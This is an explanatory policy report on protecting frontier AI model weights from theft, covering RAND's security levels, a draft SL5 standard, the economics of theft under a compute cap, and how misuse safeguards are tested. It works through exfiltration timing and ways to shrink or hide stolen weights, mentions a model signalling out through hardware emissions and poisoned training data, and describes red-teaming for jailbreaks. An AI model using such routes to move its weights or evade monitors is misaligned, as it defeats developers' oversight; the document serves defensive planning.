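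The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed about some details of SL3 and about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer with every control on the SL4 list therefore could not be sure of stopping the attackers RAND designed that list to stop.

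### How the main controls work

A developer first has to reduce the number of copies of its weights. The other controls depend on this, because a company can't guard a copy it doesn't know about. Researchers can easily leave weights on test servers, in backups or on their own machines, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. Thiergart said in 2025 that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops. At SL2, a developer keeps weights only on servers and tracks where the copies are. At SL3, it moves them to central storage with dedicated machines.

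Most employees who work with a model don't need to read its weights. A researcher can send questions to a program that runs the model and returns its answers. If the program has no command for exporting the weights, the researcher can do the job without being able to copy them. The developer also keeps the program small so that reviewers can check all of it for flaws.

One of the sharpest disagreements among RAND's experts was over how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that a developer must cut the number to a few dozen at most, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. These narrow interfaces help with that disagreement because, if they are good, hundreds of people could use the model while only a few could reach the weights file.

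Those few people should not be able to act alone. Under dual authorisation, two people must approve any sensitive operation, such as moving the weights to another machine. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing this through cryptography, for example by dividing a secret key so that neither person can use it without the other. A spy would then have to recruit or impersonate two employees. The protection is much weaker if the second person approves every request without reading it.

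Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An intruder who controls the computer's operating system may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by protecting the chip's memory. The chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a record of the software it started with. A separate server checks the signature and sends the key for decrypting the weights only if the chip is genuine and is running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and encrypts any results before the rest of the computer can see them.

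RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Commercial chips still had important gaps in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected part of the computer's main processor, although the AI chip should control it. Chip makers also do not promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. And an intruder might extract the weights by combining several permitted operations. One possible solution is to let the chip run only a fixed set of larger operations that engineers have verified do not leak data in any combination.

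SL2 does not cover insiders with legitimate access, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, the developer runs an insider programme that monitors how employees use the weights, trains staff to report suspicious approaches, and tests whether an insider could steal the model. Loyalty alone is not enough, because a spy can lie about who they work for. RAND notes that a spy might persuade an employee who wants slower AI progress that helping would slow it down. Dual authorisation and narrow interfaces limit the damage such an employee can do.

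### How long the weights take to leave

Model weights are very large, which gives defenders an advantage they lack with passwords or documents. A developer can install hardware that limits the rate at which data leaves the place where it keeps the weights, even if an intruder controls all the software. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by that rate.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and stores each in one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second, an intruder would need about 93 days to copy it out, so a security team would have that long to find them. At 100 megabits per second, copying would take about 22 hours, and the theft could start and finish over a weekend.

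A thief can shorten these times by making the file smaller. Ordinary compression probably saves little, because weights contain few repeated patterns. Rounding each number to four bits rather than eight halves the times, to about 46 days and 11 hours, and models often work nearly as well afterward. Rounding to two bits would halve the times again but reduce quality more. A regulator should therefore base the calculation on the smallest version of the model that would still be dangerous, which may be much smaller than the developer's own file.

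Legitimate traffic makes a low limit harder to maintain. If a word takes up about six bytes, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words a second, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers but far too little for a popular public service. If 100,000 users each receive 50 words a second, their answers take up 240 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in a little over nine hours. A thief using the whole connection would interrupt the service and attract attention, but one who managed to hide the weights in 1% of the traffic would need about 39 days, or half that if the weights were rounded to four bits.

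RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both could be right about different systems. A cluster used only for training can have a very low limit because it has no public users, but a model that serves millions of people cannot. Such limits are therefore especially suitable for a compute gate, where the regulator is concerned with a model still in training.

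The limit has to cover every way the weights could leave. If the developer keeps copies at ten sites, each with its own limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief inside all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in about nine days. A terabyte also fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so network limits achieve little if people can carry storage devices in and out. RAND's SL4 controls therefore ban devices near the weights.

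A slow connection also helps only if someone notices the theft before it finishes. RAND reports that most advanced intruders remain hidden for years, so even a theft that takes 93 days could finish undetected. During training, however, a developer can also delete old checkpoints. If it keeps none for longer than 30 days, a thief taking a rounded four-bit copy at 1 megabit per second would have only about two-thirds of any checkpoint when the original was deleted. Deletion can't protect the final model, which the developer has to keep.

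### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, concentrates on controls that take years to prepare, and later versions will add many others. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research. At that point, they expect the model's main value to come from the research it does inside the company, so the developer would lose less by cutting it off from the internet than it would today.

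The draft describes a network with no outside connections. Smaller "Weight Enclaves" within it contain the systems that work directly with the weights. Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and engineers may not write and run code there interactively. AI models can try out experimental code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. Hardware limits the data leaving each enclave, and anything above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

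The physical requirements draw on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete enclosure, windows are normally forbidden, and all equipment must use wired connections. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors that admit only one person at a time. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure areas at all times. Computers that process the weights sit in shielded racks that reduce radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The shielding is partly a defence against the model itself, since an advanced model might be able to send messages by varying the signals its hardware emits.

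The developer would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. All employees would fill in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and those in the most sensitive jobs would also be interviewed and intensively monitored. The authors call this the strongest vetting a private company could feasibly do, but doubt it is enough against the most capable states. The draft also lets the company's own security chief certify its facilities, though a regulator adopting the standard would presumably want an outsider to do that.

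Two further problems remain unsolved. Training data comes from outside, so an attacker could plant material in it that sabotages the model or makes it misbehave later. The draft proposes holding this data in a separate area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing anything flagged. But it acknowledges that no available screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers. It also leaves open whether a developer can adequately protect long-distance links between sites, even with encryption equipment from two different suppliers.

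The uncertainty about those links could limit the size of a training run. Developers that spread a run over several data centres have to synchronise the copies of the model, and each exchange can involve about as much data as the model itself. At 1 megabit per second, one exchange for the trillion-parameter model would take 93 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day, with someone carrying encrypted drives between sites, but they call this speculative. If it doesn't work, a rule that required SL5 would in effect restrict each run to the power and chips available at a single site.

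### Why the work has to start years ahead

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It plans for them to do the slow work in advance, so that a company could switch to full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. A developer that has not done this work cannot expect to switch that quickly.

A late start is probably hardest to make up for with chips. Designers must include features such as protected memory before they send a chip's final design to the factory, so developers have to agree their requirements with chip makers years before they can use the chips. If a regulator announces a requirement after the design is final, the developer has to wait for the next generation of chips or find a less secure substitute.

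Buildings need similar planning, because a continuous shielded enclosure affects the walls, power supply, ventilation and choice of site. According to the draft, developers cannot add such features to an existing facility at short notice. Staffing also takes time, because a company needs enough vetted people to keep two in every secure area around the clock, and everyone without the top clearance, including repair technicians, needs an escort. Thiergart thinks the normal US clearance process is too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many non-US citizens. She thinks the industry needs a new system, which will also take time to build.

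RAND advises developers to get one level's controls working properly before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But if a developer has to move up several levels in a few years, RAND suggests starting the slowest parts of the higher levels alongside the lower-level controls. A regulator could require this, for example by approving a modest increase in compute for a developer with working SL3 controls only if it had already ordered secure chips and begun building an SL4 or SL5 facility. The developer would then be less likely to reach the next gate still several years away from having the security it needs.

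In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Intelligence agencies know which attacks other states are using, and they can vet staff and test defences in ways that companies cannot. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insider credentials. He also proposes that the government own the SL5 facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

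Government help would complicate an international agreement. The agencies best placed to protect a developer from foreign theft are also best placed to steal from foreign developers. A company is unlikely to let another country's intelligence service inspect its defences, and its own government may refuse to tell an international regulator how it tested those defences.

The technical outlook has improved since 2024, at least for running trained models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, August 2026) argues that operators can now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for this purpose. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It also relies on formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that a component meets its specification. RAND recommends such centres for national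 security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use.

This is a proposal for a facility, and RAND says the next steps are detailed design and a prototype. It also leaves training largely unsolved, because researchers change their software throughout a training run and a centre with fixed software would be little use to them. The draft standard requires tests and signatures for every new version, but nobody seems to have shown that this works for a frontier run. A regulator that demanded SL5 for training in 2027 should know that it would probably be extending the halt until at least 2028, though that might be the right decision for a sufficiently dangerous model.

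Many SL3 controls should be quicker to introduce. A company can reduce the number of people with access, remove stray copies and require two approvals mainly by changing its software and working practices, which probably takes weeks or months. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 could be enough for such changes, but it would be far too short for a new building or chip.

### What the levels cost in research speed

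SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice that many companies already follow. RAND expects SL4 and above to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience. At SL5, for instance, an engineer is not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault.

The draft standard would also slow safety research. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, so under the standard they would have to work in an enclave. They could no longer adjust their code immediately after seeing a result, because every change would have to be tested and signed. The same restriction would apply to anyone who fine-tunes the model to make it safer. A developer could reduce the delays by running early experiments on smaller models and using the enclave only for final experiments, though some dangerous behaviour may not appear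 in smaller models.

Thiergart gives other reasons to expect a slowdown. Government programmes often divide secret information so strictly that each employee knows only a small part of the project, and she thinks this would make AI research prohibitively slow. Developers could avoid some travel and network connections by putting engineers next to remote data centres, but she says the engineers don't want to move to the desert. The draft standard allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, which solves that problem but adds buildings and long-distance links to protect.

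Nobody seems to have a good measurement of how much research a developer would lose. RAND's experts disagreed widely about the drawbacks and benefits of the SL4 and SL5 controls that most affect productivity and collaboration. A company that dislikes a rule can easily exaggerate how much it slows research, and security specialists may underestimate the slowdown because they don't do the research. The regulator could learn more from a trial in which one team works under SL4 restrictions for a few months.

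Nevo argues that the market will not produce enough security, because a company that invests heavily in it falls behind its competitors and bears only part of the harm from a theft. A compute gate that applies to every developer would reduce this competitive disadvantage, though research would still slow across the industry.

Even SL5 for the weights does not fully protect the methods that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a thief who steals such a method can do more within a compute limit. Limits on outgoing data do little to protect methods, because an employee can reveal one in a single conversation. The study therefore has five separate levels for protecting methods, and forecasts that the upper ones will restrict daily work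 even more than weight security does. A developer might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and a lower level for its methods, but the regulator should then assume that competitors will eventually learn the methods.

### Where developers stand

Companies' statements about their security are hard to place on RAND's scale. Despite the similar name, Anthropic's ASL-3, which it first applied to a model in May 2025, was not a claim to have reached RAND's SL3, because it left out sophisticated insiders. SL3 covers insiders as senior as a leading member of the research team.

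Nevo's essay, which is undated but relies on sources from 2025, criticises two other companies for aiming too low. He writes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. By RAND's definition, SL2 would not protect those models from criminal groups or insiders. He also writes that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. OpenAI's April 2025 framework does require security controls for such models, but the company sets the standard itself, and outsiders can learn little from that commitment about which attackers the controls would stop. Both companies may have changed their plans since.

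Outside estimates are informal and rather old. Belfield thought in 2024 that no company had reached SL3. On 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She based this on her own contact with the companies, and stressed that none of it was public. She is well placed to know, but she also leads an effort to persuade companies and governments to spend more on security. Both developers and attackers have had 18 months to improve since then.

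Few facts are verified, and none establishes any company's security level. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard in March 2026, though the draft states that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run suggests that its leaders thought its security needed to improve first.

It seems that no developer trains frontier models at SL5, since the people trying to make that possible are aiming for 2028 or 2029. It is unclear whether any developer has fully reached SL3 or SL4. A regulator could find out more by asking each company how many people can access the weights, how many copies exist and how fast data can leave each site, and then checking the answers.

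## Choosing the security level for a model that does not yet exist

Before a developer can protect a planned model, the regulator has to decide which attackers the protection should stop. It has to start from a forecast of what the model will be able to do. It can then ask who would want those abilities and why, and identify the strongest attacker who might plausibly try to steal the weights. It can then choose a security level that should stop that attacker, with a margin in case the forecast is wrong.

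### Forecasting the model's abilities

The forecast can start from the best existing model's test results and the size of the planned run, but it should also account for better methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that these multiply effective compute roughly threefold a year. A run that uses ten times the compute of the last one and starts a year later would then have about 30 times the effective compute. Techniques applied after pretraining can add large gains at little cost, and they are particularly hard to forecast because the developer may not have invented them yet.

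The regulator could ask several forecasters how likely the model is to cross each capability threshold, because nobody can reliably predict which new abilities a thirtyfold increase in training compute will produce.

Early warnings can help with this choice. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that might become dangerous before its next full assessment. When a model reaches one, staff examine how close it is to the real threshold and prepare a response. If progress is so fast that the safety buffer is too small, they may also test more often or move the alert threshold. At a compute gate, the buffer has to cover the whole approved increase in compute. If the best existing model has already reached an alert threshold, the regulator should probably assume that the next model will cross the real threshold unless the developer can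 show otherwise.

Forecasters have better evidence about how much models help with AI research than about how much they help with weapons. Outsiders may try harder than the developer to get weapons help from a model, so the developer's own tests can underestimate the danger. Google DeepMind does not expect any outsider to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it also uses its own rate of progress to judge how much its models speed up research. A regulator could ask for records of that progress, although they would only show what existing models have done.

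### What two developers recommend

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found measures to secure weights in 11 of the 12 company policies it compared. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to RAND's security levels, which makes their recommendations easier to compare. Google DeepMind's recommendations come from version 3.1 of its framework (April 2026), and Anthropic's come from its recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.1 seems to be the newest version of Google DeepMind's framework, since the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) uses a risk category that version 3.1 introduced.

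| What the model can do | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with few or moderate resources to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | For known chemical and biological weapons, precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | No separate level | Roughly SL4 |
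| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | No threshold |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | SL2+ (exploratory) | No threshold |
| Greatly accelerate AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4 if progress doubles |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 |

"SL2+" is Google DeepMind's term for SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures include background checks, a team that watches for insider threats, and exercises in which testers imitate advanced hacking groups. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, this is a higher standard than the company previously applied to misuse risks. Nevo's criticism that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 is therefore at least partly out of date.

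SL2+ is also closer to SL3 than its name suggests, because RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders and criminal groups. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of controls, so a regulator that used these recommendations would still have to specify the controls.

The two companies do not differ much on known weapons. Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it from a company with good security. This is reasonable if the thief is also the user. But a criminal group might steal the weights to sell them, or publish them after a failed ransom demand, and then people with no hacking skills could use the model. Google DeepMind accepts that a leak could be "highly damaging". A regulator should therefore consider who might steal the weights for profit as well as who might want a weapon.

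Anthropic reserves SL4 for a more capable model, one that could do the work of a leading specialist in weapons development. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that currently could not develop a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists. The weapon could cause as much harm as COVID-19 or more. Such a team, or a state backing it, could put substantial resources into stealing the model's weights. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold concerns people with fewer resources, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from the two companies describing different models.

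For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It still recommends only SL2+, because defenders could use AI to protect their systems, society could adapt, and higher security would slow innovation. This reasoning depends on defenders acting before a thief does. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a similar race, in which selected defenders get early access and have to put protections in place before an adversary obtains an equivalent model. The paper assumes each side has a constant chance of finishing at any moment. If defenders would take six months on average and the adversary a year, the defenders finish first two-thirds of the time.

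In that calculation, both sides start when the defenders get access. If a thief takes the weights during training, the thief may be able to attack for months before the defenders start. Google DeepMind's argument is therefore weaker for a model in training than for one that defenders already use.

The companies differ most clearly over models that speed up AI research without replacing the researchers. Google DeepMind recommends SL3, while Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Google DeepMind argues that the acceleration would come from many models working within the company's own systems, so the weights alone would be worth less. That may be true for a criminal group, but a state with a strong AI industry could probably build similar systems or steal the code for them along with the weights.

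At a compute gate, the model to be trained does not exist yet, so it cannot meet Google DeepMind's threshold, which applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development". Anthropic's threshold also counts expected progress, so it can apply before the model exists.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend about SL4 for fully automated research, which looks low by RAND's definitions. Google DeepMind warns that anyone with such a model and enough compute might quickly reach much more powerful capabilities, with possibly catastrophic results. Anthropic wants developers to show that even users backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. A leading state could easily make such a model a top priority, which would call for SL5.

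The likely explanation is that nobody can yet provide SL5 for training and that both companies are weighing security against the burden on research. A regulator might also settle for SL4, but it should then say openly that it accepts a risk of theft by the most capable states. It should not copy Google DeepMind's exceptions, which let the company use weaker security if that security at least matches what others apply to similar models, or if the company judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

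### What a theft is worth

Attackers are likely to try to steal a model if theft pays on average, meaning that the chance of success multiplied by the model's value is greater than the cost of the attempt. To use invented figures, if a model is worth the $2 billion it would cost to reproduce and one attempt costs $10 million, theft pays whenever its chance of success is above 0.5% ($10 million divided by $2 billion).

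No developer can be confident of keeping the chance that low. Even if security improved until only 5% of attempts succeeded, a thief would still expect to gain $100 million from each $10 million attempt. Raising the cost of an attempt to $100 million would help, but a thief would still break even at that success rate. The regulator should therefore assume that capable attackers will try, probably more than once.

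Penalties can change the result more than the direct costs of an attempt do. Suppose investigators identify the thief half the time and the punishment costs the thief $1 billion. The expected cost of an attempt rises from $10 million to $510 million, and theft pays only if it has more than a 25.5% chance of success. Penalties deter only thieves who can be identified and punished, so they are more useful against a company than against a hostile state.

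The cost of reproducing a model is a reasonable estimate of its value to someone who could reproduce it. But a state may lack the chips, engineers or time to reproduce it, in which case the model is worth whatever the state could do with it. A government that expected a military advantage, or several years of faster research, might value it at $50 billion. At that value, a $10 million attempt to steal the model would break even with a 0.02% chance of success.

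A high valuation also attracts stronger attackers. RAND's strongest class of attacker can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. Spending that much to steal a model worth $2 billion makes sense only if the chance of success is at least 50%, but for a model worth $50 billion, a 2% chance is enough. In this example, the higher valuation raises the required level from SL4 to SL5.

A compute cap could raise a state's valuation further because it closes the legal way of getting a better model. Commey treats theft as one of several routes to a substitute, alongside independent development, distillation, access through intermediaries and the release of a competing model. In his model, an actor puts more effort into these routes when access is more valuable, and less when it expects to get a substitute soon anyway. The return on the first bit of effort is proportional to

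1 / (λ + ρ)²

where λ is the rate at which the actor would obtain a substitute without special effort, and ρ is its discount rate, which measures how much less it values access later than access now.

Suppose a state would get an equivalent model in one year on average, so λ is 1, and a compute cap lengthens the average wait to four years, so λ falls to 0.25. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the return on the first bit of effort becomes about 12 times as large. These figures are again invented, but the effect should be real for any state that expected to train its own model and no longer can.

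The cap can also keep a stolen model useful for longer. When developers release better models every few months, a stolen one soon falls behind, but during a halt it may remain among the best in the world for years. If the regulator approves one developer's run before the others', every intelligence service will know where the next leading model will be.

Some effects of a cap reduce the incentive to steal a model. If the limit rises in small steps, each new model is only a little better than the last, so a thief gains less by stealing it. If inspectors check how large data centres are used, a thief may find it risky to train the stolen model further. A state that is allowed to train up to the same limit as everyone else also has less reason to steal. The cap therefore probably raises the value of theft most for states outside the agreement and for members with few chips or poor methods. A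 regulator could reduce the temptation to steal by approving runs of similar size at about the same time in several countries.

### Can members of an agreement trust one another?

Anthropic expects that developers in a credible regime could stop treating one another as threats. If this is right, a regulator could choose a much lower security level. There is a good case that it holds for companies, because a company whose models are regularly inspected could not easily sell a service based on a stolen model and could lose its permission to train. Anthropic also envisions a regime that enforces its safety recommendations, so a member that stole a model would still have to show that it was using the model safely.

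Excluding member states from the list of attackers is much riskier, because theft is a convenient way to cheat on a compute limit. A secret training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can look for both. Stolen weights are easy to hide, and a state can run the model in data centres it is allowed to have. Inspectors might find that the state had stayed within the compute limit, even though it was using a model it could not have trained within that limit.

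The regime would need severe penalties to deter its members from stealing models. Suppose a member values a model at $50 billion and has a 10% chance of stealing it. Each attempt is worth about $5 billion on average. If there is a 50% chance that the other members find out, only a penalty of about $10 billion or more would deter the theft. Losing the right to train for several years might be a severe enough penalty. But the other members would have to be willing to impose it on a powerful state, probably on the basis of secret intelligence.

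A member state might also withdraw. If each member has a 5% chance of withdrawing in any year, a given member has about a 23% chance of leaving within five years. It would keep any weights it had stolen, and it could use agents it had placed in foreign companies while still a member. Developers would need years to move up a security level in response.

Even if every member is honest, the threat from outsiders sets a minimum security level. If all the states capable of the strongest operations in RAND's classification joined and complied, SL4 might be enough against the rest. If one of them stayed out, the developer would still need SL5. Members can also act through outsiders, for example by paying a criminal group to steal the weights, which makes the theft harder to trace.

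Anthropic's claim therefore holds only if the regime can detect theft as well as secret training, and only while its members stay in it. After several years of successful inspections, a regulator could still relax measures that a developer can quickly restore, such as very low limits on outgoing data. It should keep the requirements for secure chips and buildings, because replacing these would take longer than any plausible notice period for withdrawal.

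Good security would also make the agreement more stable, because members that cannot steal from one another have less reason to suspect that the others are secretly ahead.

### Attackers with AI tools

RAND's attacker classes are becoming a poorer guide to what an attacker can do, because AI tools can make up for a lack of staff and money. NDTV Profit's *New AI Models, Critical Threshold, And A Design Debate* reported that, according to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step" if it has the right tools and access. In an internal test designed to exclude problems the model might have seen in training, Astra found two real, previously unknown flaws.

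These are the company's own results, and finding flaws is only part of stealing weights. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber functions to vetted users at first. But a model trained in 2027 may still be worth stealing in 2029, and its developer cannot assume that attackers will still lack tools like Astra by then. The regulator should consider what attackers may be able to do in the last year the weights need protection.

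Adding one level to every requirement would be a crude way to allow for this. If a criminal group had ten professionals and AI let each do the work of ten people, the group could match the hacking capacity of a standard state operation. It would still lack the state's legal cover, its ability to intercept communications and its experience in placing agents. A regulator worried about such a group could require SL4 protection for networks and software while accepting SL3 for buildings. The right level for staff controls is harder to choose, because AI may also make it easier to impersonate colleagues or job applicants.

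Defenders can use the same tools, so attackers will not necessarily gain the advantage. A developer can have its best internal model search for security flaws before anyone else has access to a model of that quality. The results would also help the regulator choose a security level. If AI agents with $100,000 worth of compute can reach the weights in a test, the regulator should expect amateurs and small criminal groups to do the same fairly soon, whatever RAND's table implies about their budgets.

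Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal information to employees who are not authorised to see it. The security level should therefore also cover what internal models can read.

### When stolen methods are enough

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a thief who gets the training methods rather than the weights may be able to improve several generations of models, but only with compute, data and skilled engineers. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before publication would not have had a working model, but could have made every later language model they trained much more useful.

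Which thief is most dangerous therefore depends on what there is to steal. A criminal group without a large computing cluster would gain little directly from a training method, though it could sell the method. A state with plenty of chips but weaker training methods might gain more from the method than from any single model.

A compute cap makes stolen training methods especially attractive to states that intend to obey it. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a state steals methods that make its training three times as efficient. It can stay within the limit and train a model that would previously have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an inspector who counts its compute will find nothing wrong. The state can also claim that its own researchers discovered the methods, which is plausible because laboratories often arrive at similar ideas independently. The advantage may last only weeks if others soon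 find the same methods, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods may remain valuable for years.

Methods are also easier to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought that even amateurs could plausibly exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. These weaknesses come mostly from the defender's mistakes, so better-funded attackers are not the only concern.

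If methods are likely to leak, a regulator might ask whether expensive weight security is still worthwhile. Commey's model can be used to estimate this, because the rates of independent routes can be added together. In an invented example, a state could obtain an AI model by stealing the weights at a rate of 0.4 a year, by training its own with stolen methods at 0.3, and by distillation at 0.3. The total rate is 1 a year, so the state would wait one year on average. Perfect weight security removes the first route and lowers the total to 0.6, so the average wait becomes 20 months, eight months longer.

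Eight months could be enough for defenders to repair important systems, but it might not justify a very expensive facility. For a group that cannot train its own model, and so lacks the second route, weight security would raise the average wait from about 17 months to 40, a gain of nearly two years. Securing the methods is not a substitute for securing the weights, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

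### Adding a margin

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A margin should be larger when the damage from a theft would be much greater than the cost of extra security. The regulator can compare the two directly. A higher level is worth requiring if

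chance of crossing the threshold × reduction in the chance of theft × harm from a theft > extra cost of the higher level.

Suppose that the theft of a model above the threshold would cause $100 billion of harm, and that moving from SL3 to SL4 would reduce the chance of theft from 30% to 10% and cost $1 billion, including delays. SL4 is worthwhile if the model has more than a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, so the regulator should require it even if forecasters are 90% sure that the model will stay below.

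The estimate of harm is the weak part of this calculation. Stelling and colleagues compared the safety policies of 12 developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A regulator that used such undefined terms could defend almost any security level after the fact. The regulator should publish its estimates of harm before it receives an application, so that it cannot adjust them to suit a particular developer.

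The margin for error should also be added only once. To be safe, a forecaster may overestimate the model's abilities, an intelligence analyst may assume an unusually strong attacker, and the regulator may add another security level. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they could lead the regulator to require SL5 for almost every run. It would be better for forecasters and analysts to give their best estimates, with ranges, and leave the margin to the regulator.

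When the calculation calls for a higher security level than the developer has, the regulator could still approve a smaller increase in compute, such as threefold instead of tenfold. This would make the forecast less uncertain and the model less attractive to steal. The regulator could also require tests during training and set in advance the results at which the run must stop. The developer would still have to be able to protect the weights up to that point.

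## Showing that misuse safeguards are ready

Securing a model's weights does not stop its customers from misusing it. Before release, a developer also has to show that its misuse safeguards are ready, with evidence that they close each known route to severe harm for a particular kind of release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

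The kind of release limits which safeguards the developer can use. Screening and bans work only when the model runs on the developer's own servers, and customers who can fine-tune a model may train its refusals away. OpenAI may therefore require a new assessment when it adds fine-tuning or publishes weights, even if the model has not changed.

### From routes to pass marks

Under OpenAI's framework, staff first list the plausible routes from a release to severe harm. For each route, they choose safeguards, decide how to measure whether each one works, and set the result it must reach. They then compile a Safeguards Report, which shows which safeguards cover each route and gives the evidence for each safeguard, the remaining risk, and any important limits of the information in the report.

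An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find that the safeguards are not good enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can make it without the group.

Suppose one of the routes is that a novice uses a public chatbot to learn how to make a known biological weapon. The framework describes three claims that could close this route, and one may be enough if the evidence for it is good:

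- The novice cannot get the help, even by trying to trick the model.
- Monitoring catches the novice before the misuse reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Only people who can be trusted with the model have access to it.

The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from red teams, people or systems that attack a protection to test it. They look for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its safeguards are meant to prevent, and record how much time and money the search took. For monitoring, OpenAI suggests measuring how many harmful conversations the monitors catch, how quickly staff respond, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. For restricted access, it suggests admitting users in stages and watching for abuse.

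OpenAI used to repeat its tests of dangerous capabilities on the model with its safeguards switched on. It now calls that approach flawed, probably because a safeguarded model can fail such a test by refusing plain questions. That failure is little evidence that the safeguards would stop a user who keeps trying.

The framework requires staff to set a threshold for each safeguard but doesn't specify how strict it must be. The overall standard is only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment for this reason. The criticism is fair, because a developer that sets its own threshold after seeing the results can almost always meet it.

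A regulator could state the pass mark in terms of an attacker's effort. For example, it could require that ten experienced testers with a month and $100,000 of compute find no method that gets useful answers to most of a set of weapons questions. These figures should be higher for a route that only a well-funded group would take than for one that a lone novice would take.

### How the layers work

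The developer trains the model to refuse by rewarding it for declining dangerous requests. The developer can also vary how cautious the model is. For example, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

Classifiers check conversations as they happen. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Each scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. A lower cut-off catches more of the dangerous requests but also blocks more of the harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this its "safety margin". When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, a less capable model answers instead.

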